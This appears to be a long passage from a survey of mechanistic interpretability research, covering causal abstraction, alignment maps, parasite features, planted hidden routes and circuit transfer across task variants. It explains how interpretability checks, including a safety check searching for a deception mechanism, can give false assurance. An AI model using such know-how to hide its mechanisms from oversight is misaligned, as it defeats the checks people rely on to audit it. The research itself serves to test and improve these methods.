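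In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had already reported such illusions. Their two-layer transformers predicted the next bracket in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position. Researchers often simplify lists like these by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues ran the networks with the simplified lists and compared the results with those of the original networks.

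With only four directions, the simplified networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals on strings whose structure had appeared in training. On new structures, the originals remained almost perfect, but the simplified networks often disagreed with them. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the originals needed for new structures. Anyone who studied only the simplified networks would have underestimated how well the originals generalize.

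Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. When the researchers gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring position, the simplified networks matched the originals on everything except more deeply nested strings. On those, the originals were right about 75% of the time, and the simplified networks did slightly better.

The problem also appeared in somewhat larger networks trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well in JavaScript, PHP and Go, especially when the next character belonged to a name used earlier. For such names, simplifying a single head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. The match was not clearly worse on more deeply nested Java code. All of these networks were small. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one component at a time and did not use interchange interventions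 to test named variables.

Fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might help, but a network can represent a feature weakly and still depend on it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks trained on several tasks whose representations look very similar to those of networks trained on only the easy task. The easy features affect behaviour, but an analyst who finds them may miss other features unless the analyst already knows what to look for.

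More recent research has found similar problems with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two tools now used on language models. A transcoder uses features like those of a sparse autoencoder to imitate part of a layer's computation. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, attribute part of the problem to the directions of the features, which are directions the model uses on familiar text but not on other text.

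Lim and colleagues rotate the features towards the new directions and then refit them. To test the result, they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score for its answer falls. A larger fall means the explanation picked out features that matter more. With a transcoder for GPT-2 small and prompts designed to elicit false statements, the repair raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96. With a sparse autoencoder for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, the measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The repair also needs about 2,000 sets of activations from the new kind of text, so it can't be done before such text is available.

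Small changes in wording can change an interpretation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On average across layers, about 11 of the 20 stayed the same with a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, and about 18 with a transcoder for the same model. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of these substitutions. Special training reduced the largest possible mismatch between one autoencoder and GPT-2 by about 90%, but the researchers could still guarantee for only two or three of the 20 features that they would survive rewording.

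*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if researchers running a safety check search a simplified network for a mechanism of deception and find none, they have learned only that the simplified network does not appear to contain one. The review recommends treating the simplified network as a proposed causal abstraction of the original and testing whether their mechanisms match.

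## Can a network pass the test without containing the mechanism?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ran the interchange test for indirect object identification (IOI) on language models with random weights. The models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even though they had learned nothing and so contained no procedure for finding the right name.

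The score came from the alignment map. Distributed alignment search (DAS) considers only rotations of the internal state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. A more flexible map can find variables that a rotation would miss, but it can also perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform. It matters for projection whether these false matches fail on new inputs. If they do, testing on new inputs would be enough to rule them out.

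### Maps without restrictions

Let $\phi$ be a reversible function that turns an internal state $h$ into two parts, $v$ for the variable and $r$ for everything else. A swap takes $v$ from the source and $r$ from the base, then converts the result back into a state that the network can process:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}(v_{\text{source}},\, r_{\text{base}}).$$

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be anything, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. These include that different inputs produce different internal states and that every possible output has some internal state that leads to it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe the assumptions slightly differently. They say the network must already give the right answers on the inputs considered, be large enough for the algorithm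 to fit, and have roughly reversible layers.

Hierarchical equality shows why these assumptions are enough. Take the base (5, 5, 2, 7) and the source (1, 4, 3, 3), and suppose the map labels the base's state ("match", 17) and the source's state ("differ", 42). The word records whether the first pair match, and the number identifies the input. Swapping in the source's word produces ("differ", 17). No input has that label, because the first pair of input 17 match. The map can therefore send the label to any unused state, including one from which the network outputs yes, the answer the high-level model predicts. The network never has to compare the first pair, because the map identifies each input and labels it with the result of the comparison.

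The researchers repeated the original DAS tests on hierarchical equality with more flexible maps. In the original tests, which used rotations, the first layer had matched the two-comparison model well and the third layer had scored at chance. This difference disappeared with the more flexible maps, and even networks with random weights scored above 80%. The researchers also found that a map could align the smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models, with an algorithm for IOI, even though those models can't do the task.

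An ordinary accuracy test would expose these cases. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing under any map, so the network gives its usual answer, and a network that can't do the task will get some of those swaps wrong. The perfect scores must therefore come from pairs in which base and source differ. A network that does the task well by some other method is more worrying, because an accuracy test wouldn't expose it.

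The theorem covers a fixed set of inputs and gives no reason to expect a map to work on others. A map that is purely a lookup table has no entry for a new input, while a map learned by training will produce some output, which may be wrong. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter's team found the necessary maps strikingly hard to learn, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is hard to reconcile with the 100% on IOI, unless the two statements concern different experiments.

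Some networks seem to store information in ways that rotations can't isolate, so banning more flexible maps would rule out finding those mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector stores a symbol and its length stores the symbol's position. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Nobody has a principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They found that as Pythia models trained for longer, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so a map's complexity may carry information that the score does not.

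### The argument about rocks

Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before it was applied to neural networks. On a simple theory of computation, a physical system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that each step of one corresponds to a step of the other. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this theory makes computation trivial, because almost any object runs almost any program if we can choose the pairing freely. In his 1996 paper "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?", David Chalmers replied that a program's state has parts, and that each part must correspond to its own part of the system, with the right causal relations between them.

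Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem of Sutter's team, which they regard as a stronger triviality argument because the match it guarantees already respects causal relations. They argue that if explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what would happen if things were different, then even a contrived map counts as an explanation, because it specifies which changes produce each result. They compare the theorem to results in control theory showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain something like a model of its surroundings. Those results also don't specify the model's form.

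They deny that every true claim of this sort explains much. We usually want to know how a system will behave beyond the small sample we have seen, or after further training, rather than to understand one fixed set of its answers. The task is often vaguely defined, too. They therefore prefer maps that are native to the system, and they think finding them requires knowing how the system learns. The right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

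Their main example is a second circuit for hierarchical equality. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$, and nothing uses $D_1$. We can still translate this circuit into the original one by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and setting $B_2$ to 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. On every input, $B_2$ is then 1 exactly when the second pair matches.

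The translated circuit also passes the swaps. On (5, 5, 2, 7), $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0. Copying $B_1 = 0$ from (1, 4, 3, 3) leaves $B_2$ at 0. Translating back sets $D_1$ to 0. Because $B_2$ is still 0, $D_2$ must differ from $D_1$, so $D_2$ becomes 1 and the circuit answers yes. This matches the prediction, but the answer changed because the translation rewrote $D_2$, not because $D_1$ changed.

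The difference would show up on new objects. Suppose both circuits receive arrows for the first time, and both correctly register whether each pair matches. The original circuit will get the answer right, because its last step only combines the two comparisons. In the second circuit, $D_2$ does its own computation on all four objects, so we can't infer from a correct $D_1$ that $D_2$ can handle arrows.

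Geiger and colleagues cautiously favour linear maps. These can't act as lookup tables, but they can still do what the translation of $D_1$ and $D_2$ did.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues described how a network can pass the test without containing the mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). Suppose an internal state has two coordinates. The first records some property of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output if it were active, but it is zero on every ordinary input. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged, because later layers ignore the first and the second is zero in both states. But a rotation can also pick out the diagonal between the two coordinates. A swap along the diagonal adds (1, 1) to the base and gives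 (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes as if the network normally used the property.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion because the swap exploits a direction that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly along such a direction. Suppose ordinary inputs give either (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers use only the second coordinate. The variable runs along the diagonal, so swapping it also changes the ignored first coordinate, even though the network does use the variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues are right that changing an ignored direction does not prove that the result is an illusion. The two examples differ in whether the second coordinate varies with the property without an intervention, which a researcher can check.

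Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a broader version of the problem in which both directions may be active in normal use. One direction separates inputs by some property, and an unrelated direction steers the output. If an alignment map joins them, the network appears to use the property to choose its output, a result they call a parasite feature.

Their example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man next to the counter" would take "is", and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are". They imagine adding to a normal language model one neuron that records gender and whose output connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

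Write a state as (gender, number), with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A number below zero produces "is", and one above zero produces "are". Both sentences have singular subjects, so both start below zero. If we swap one coordinate under a linear map, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction the map reads from and $w$ is the direction it writes to. A rotation must use the same direction for both. Other invertible linear maps can read gender and write mostly to number. The table shows what happens when we copy the supposed variable from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, using illustrative numbers.

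| Map | "Man" before | "Man" after | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation to the diagonal, weak number signal | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | are |
| Rotation to the diagonal, strong number signal | (−1, −3) | (0, −2) | is |
| Linear map, $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2)$ | (−1, −3) | (1, 1) | are |

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two directions exist and are not parallel, and if inputs with the same property lie close enough together compared with their distance from the point where the output flips. Rotations can't amplify the change, so they also require the gap between the two groups of inputs to be large compared with the values that normally occur along the steering direction. The first row of the table satisfies this requirement, but the second does not.

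When base and source have the same gender, the proof assumes that the model already gives the predicted answer, and this matters for projection. The proof shows only that the swap leaves the model's answer unchanged. A model that says "the woman next to the counter is" breaks the gender rule before anyone intervenes. In their experiment, the researchers counted "no change" as correct for same-gender swaps, so the test did not penalise such errors.

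### Gender, addition and sentiment in real models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the state and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. In Pythia-1b, a model that handles both gender and number correctly, swaps of the supposed gender variable strongly controlled the verb, and did so more consistently across layers than swaps made with rotations did.

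Results in other models were mixed. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, a swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 with the new map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT2-medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12, so an ordinary rotation was enough in that model to make gender appear to control the verb.

Unlike the gender rule, a carry variable is a serious candidate for explaining how a model adds two-digit numbers. The usual written method is to add the ones, carry a 1 if they total more than nine, and then add the tens. An earlier benchmark paper on interpretability methods had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right, might have a variable for the carry. If it does, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable,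 but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed on 1,000 held-out pairs.

The researchers then trained separate versions of the same map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. No reasonable method of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 7, so the map's success when the carry changes the answer by 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry.

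Two further checks supported this conclusion. The first moved states around in the map's two dimensions and showed that the sums were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement in number, a genuine variable, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their answers. The second check removed the two dimensions for addition, which lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the network can compensate for a removal, so this result isn't conclusive, and Llama may still store a carry in some non-linear form.

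All these false matches persisted on held-out pairs. In a third experiment, the researchers used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic (entertainment or food) control whether Llama judged the sentiment positive or negative. This time, the test sentences also used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. Swaps still made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other.

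Llama distinguishes concerts from breakfasts, including ones the map wasn't trained on, and pushing its state in the steering direction changes its verdict. Both features generalize, so the swaps do too. Testing on new pairs detects a map that has memorised its training data, but not one that has joined two real features of the network.

A stricter test is to compare the network's answers with those of the high-level model, without intervening on the network. The topic rule fails this test because Llama judges sentiment by the adjectives, and the gender rule fails it too. The carry passes, because the written method is always right on two-digit sums and Llama almost always is. To cast doubt on the carry, the researchers needed a control, the carry that changes the answer by 7. Such controls are easy to run and could accompany any high IIA. If the same search also finds a variable that makes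 no sense, a high score for the sensible one is weak evidence that the network uses it.

### States the network never enters on its own

Both the illusion and the parasite can leave the network in a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* compares states before and after three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, and finds that all three shift states away from their normal range. Some shifts are harmless. Suppose two coordinates always rise together, so that inputs give (1, 1) or (5, 5), and later layers use only the sign of the second. Swapping the second coordinate can produce (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but its sign is still positive, so the later layers behave the same way.

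A shift is harmful if it activates a route to the output that the network never normally uses. The intervention then gives the predicted answer for the wrong reason, or sets up a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't reveal. The extra unit in the handmade network, which stayed inactive until the first number passed 1,000, is one such route. The researchers propose a penalty that keeps swapped states close to natural ones along the directions DAS has found. In synthetic tasks, the penalty made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs.

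Telling harmless from harmful shifts is difficult because nobody knows which routes a real network uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden routes in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The routes are inactive on every benchmark prompt and activate only when an intervention pushes a later layer beyond its usual values. Switching them off shows whether a successful swap depended on them.

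The models chose between "he" and "she" or between "is" and "are". Liu and Chen trained DAS with the hidden, planted routes in place and tested it on held-out pairs. The table covers the three designs in which individual neurons leave their normal range, and shows how many of DAS's successes got most of their effect from a planted route.

| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
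| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS adjusts its rotation to produce the predicted output by the easiest route. For pronouns, that was usually the planted route rather than the model's own. For "is" and "are" in GPT-2 small, the natural signal was strong enough that DAS mostly did not use the planted route. Held-out pairs did not expose the problem, as with parasite features.

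Measuring how unusual the swapped state looks is a poor way to catch these cases. Among successful swaps on pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural state was worse than guessing at identifying those that used a planted route. This was true for every model, because those swaps tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden route, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger change.

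Their own method looks further along the network. It records the range of each later neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the swap with every later neuron held within its range and measures how much of the preference for the new answer disappears. If $m$ is the model's preference after the swap, $m_{\text{held}}$ is the preference with the neurons held in range, and $m_{\text{typical}}$ is the usual size of the preference on ordinary prompts, the score for an answer with positive $m$ is

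$$\frac{\max(0,\; m - m_{\text{held}})}{m_{\text{typical}}}.$$

Suppose the preference is 5 after the swap and falls to 1 when the neurons are held in range. If a typical preference is 4, the score is 1, because the drop of 4 equals a full typical preference. That much of the preference after the swap came from unusual activity. A variant of the method first moves each layer's activity towards the nearest natural patterns, which can reveal unusual combinations of activity even when each neuron looks normal on its own. The next table gives the range of AUC-ROC values across models and tasks for identifying successes that depended on a planted route, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

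| Detection method | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving towards natural patterns | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly by construction, because those routes produce exactly the activity that the method removes. The last column is the more realistic test, and neither version is reliable on it.

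Changing how DAS trains helped more. On GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen added a penalty for producing unnatural activity in later layers. For pronouns, the share of successes that relied on a planted route fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that held the genuine signal, it found some false successes despite the penalty. They tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

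Planted routes show that false successes can happen, but they don't show how often. When Liu and Chen examined the original models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on "is" and "are" looked suspicious when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions. Without a planted route to switch off, nobody can confirm that those successes were false. The same check caught 80% to 94% of false successes when single neurons had left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. It therefore gives real reassurance about out-of-range neurons but almost none about unusual combinations.

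### Several explanations for one network

A network can fit more than one high-level model even without any false match. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that causal abstractions are not unique, so researchers can align many algorithms with the same network. This is sometimes harmless. For example, a network that computes both comparisons in hierarchical equality fits a model that includes both and a model that includes only the first, and these models always give the same answer. It is a problem for projection when two models pass the same swaps but predict different answers to a new input. Parasite features increase the number of models that pass. They can also occur without any ambiguity, because the only match a search finds may be false.

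More swaps can rule out some of these models, and statistics can say how many swaps support a given claim. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, which a sample can estimate. To know it to within $\varepsilon$, with probability of error at most $\delta$, a standard bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

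swaps. At 95% confidence, that is 738 swaps for a margin of 0.05 and 18,445 for a margin of 0.01. The bound assumes that the experimenter fixed the number in advance. Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes chance successes more likely to count. Asiaee gives intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. The more efficient version cut the number of swaps by a factor of 10 to 30. In a test on a simplified classifier of handwritten digits, it needed 342 swaps instead of 9,849 to establish an IIA above 0.95.

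The result holds only for the population of swaps that the researcher chose. Asiaee simplified the classifier by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activity varied most. When each of these units had a one in ten chance of being swapped, the simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was one in two, the same two networks agreed only 69% of the time. Asiaee also states that the method estimates a score and can't establish whether the proposed abstraction captures the real causal structure. Applied to the carry variable in Llama, it would certify a high IIA for what is probably a parasite.

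*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to guarantee that a causal model is right about interventions nobody has run. The method starts with every candidate model that fits the observations, performs an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and discards those that predicted the result incorrectly. It repeats this until no allowed intervention can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones agree with it on every allowed intervention, including the untested ones.

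The researchers tried this on networks that read coloured digits, in images where colour always went with the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when they edited a single digit so that its colour and shape no longer matched, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify what each network was responding to.

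The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates, a condition that also fails with a parasite feature. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so certificates for interventions on that unit could be worthless without any sign of it. Running 20 extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the worthless certificates.

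## Does a network use one mechanism for a whole task?

A real mechanism may handle only some of the inputs that people group under one task. Researchers label a set of sentences "indirect object identification" (IOI), but GPT-2 small may not process them all the same way. If the model uses one procedure when a sentence introduces Mary first and another when it introduces John first, a finding about the first kind of sentence is little help in predicting how the model handles the second.

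Most research on this question compares circuits. Researchers treat the network as a set of components joined by edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. They find a circuit on one set of prompts and then test it on another set. In the test, every edge outside the circuit carries activations from a prompt that lacks the relevant information. If the circuit still gives the network's usual answers, it has transferred. A common score is faithfulness:

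$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the intact network, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge disrupted. If $m$ is 4 for $G$, 3 for $C$ and −1 for $\varnothing$, faithfulness is $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. A score above 1 is also a failure to match the network, because it means that the preference for the right answer is stronger in the circuit than in the whole network.

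### The IOI circuit on ordinary and altered sentences

The IOI circuit matched GPT-2 small well on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the sentences on which it matched the model worst. They paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 others, which supplied the activations outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ.

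The circuit did worst on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the full model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". In six of the ten worst pairs, the gift was a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. But the other four pairs involved the basketball, and the dataset had only eight gifts.

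Some of the divergence arose because the test was harsher than the original ones. It let the sentences that supplied the outside activations differ in place and gift as well as names. When the researchers matched the place and gift, the average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59. Even then, the worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above the average, and on the worst sentences the circuit gave a high probability to a wrong name. A circuit for another task, completing "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94, did better. Its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

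Other tests changed the sentences. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small excludes whichever name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors, and the model did get worse on such sentences. Mentioning the giver a third time didn't hurt its performance, so the extra mention alone wasn't the cause. They had used a mechanism to correctly predict behavior on new inputs, although they accept that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also didn't fully understand what the model was doing on them.

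*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding "Mary was happy." before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occurred twice. The three-step procedure would now remove both names, leaving none. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. The table shows how strongly, on average, the model preferred the right name.

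| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit found on these sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the model because of how researchers test circuits. Its heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John". The test disrupts every other path into them, so they can't detect that "Mary" also occurs twice, and the circuit reliably excludes John. In the full model, those heads receive input about both repetitions. The new circuits contain the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 edges for each extra mention of the right name.

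Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, and its components do. But predictions based on the three-step procedure or the original circuit would both have been wrong. The procedure implied that the model would have no basis for an answer, and the circuit implied almost no loss of performance. The model also does better when the right name comes first in the sentence. The researchers traced this to one head but left the full explanation to later work.

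### 136 pairs of task variants

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer more systematically, on four tasks:

- IOI, with variants that changed the order of the names, used three people, added a sentence, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X".
- Entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model names the contents of one box. Variants changed the number of boxes, the position of the box in question, the punctuation and the labels.
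- Addition, in symbols or words, with two or three numbers.
- Sequence completion, where the model continues a repeating list of names.

They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on the tasks it could do reasonably well. For each variant of a task, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of the model's edges, then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task.

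A circuit from one variant will rarely score exactly as well on a second variant as the second's own circuit does, so the researchers needed a threshold for failure. They drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored its own circuit on both, and noted the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the variant's noise floor at the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded, typically about 6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as a failure if the first variant's circuit scored below the second's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

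| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. In Qwen, the circuit for the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. The last box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, compared with 0.80 for the first box's own circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that a one-way result like this could mean either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two are distinct but overlap.

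The rule counts a score of 1.22 as a success because it penalises only scores that are too low. Given the IOI result, a score that high might instead be a side effect of disrupting the rest of the network, so some of the 43 two-way transfers may be poor matches.

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. In all three models, one of these pairs was IOI with names and IOI with "Person X" labels. Three others compared the last box in a list of eight with an earlier one. But some of the failures were small. On questions about the fourth box, Qwen's circuit for the last box scored 92% and its circuit for the fourth box scored 98%, a gap of 6 points when the noise floor was 5.3.

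A single faithful circuit doesn't show that there is only one mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search had combined edges from both circuits. A researcher who treated the mixed prompts as one task could not have detected this from the scores.

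### 75 circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. The words came from four frequency bands in the training data of the Pythia models, with word length matched across bands, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. Three independent searches for each model and condition, across five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

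The circuits looked specialised by band, but repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common ones. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges in a band's circuits appeared in all three searches.

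To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in just one. Adding the edges found only for rare words helped nearly as much with common words as with rare ones, which suggests that these edges don't do something specific to rare words. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core, which recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in models above 70 million parameters.

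The result depends on what the test keeps. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components and the circuit includes only three of those edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps the three and disrupts the other 37. Source-level evaluation keeps all 40, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Most circuit research uses something like source-level evaluation. For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised accuracy from about 12% to 97%. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would have concluded that these edges were almost enough on their own, and missed that different searches make up the missing accuracy with different edges.

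Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions. They copied the model's whole internal state at the last word of a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and checked whether the model then gave the source prompt's target. In models with more than 70 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The researchers take this as confirmation that the internal states are interchangeable.

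These swaps are weaker evidence than the transfer tests. In three of the five models, the swap worked best at the last layer, where the state at the final word nearly determines the answer. A swap there would probably succeed even if the model used different procedures for rare and common words. However, the model's answer stabilized in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

A method that never finds a difference would also have produced these results, so the researchers built a positive control, a case where they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and disabling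 the feed-forward parts of the same layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual analysis on those six.

| Measure | Rare and common words | Two known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, same condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Gain on other conditions, relative to own | 81–97% | −6% |

The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them. A second set of 75 circuits, for choosing between "is" and "are", also transferred well between frequency bands. Both experiments varied only word frequency, and copying a word arguably requires the same steps however rare the word is.

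### One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

A model can also use a mechanism outside the task in which researchers found it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. Although language models represent months in a circle, Llama does not find the answer by moving six steps around it.

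The researchers ran distributed alignment search (DAS) separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. In all four tasks, the model combined its two inputs at the last word in layer 18. They then swapped states between tasks. For example, copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February". These swaps worked about as often as the model answers months questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

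Swaps in the other direction distinguish the two hypotheses. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March. If the state in layer 18 held a month, copying it into an addition prompt should give the same result for both, but the model gave different numbers. More than 60% of these swaps produced the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, as correct.

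DAS learned each subspace within a single task, so it was not trained to make swaps between tasks succeed. This result is therefore harder to dismiss than the false carry variable that Sutter and colleagues found in the same model, because their search was trained on the effect it was tested for.

Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do much of the addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, one group encodes that the sum is even and another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. No group has a cycle of 12, although months repeat in a cycle of 12.

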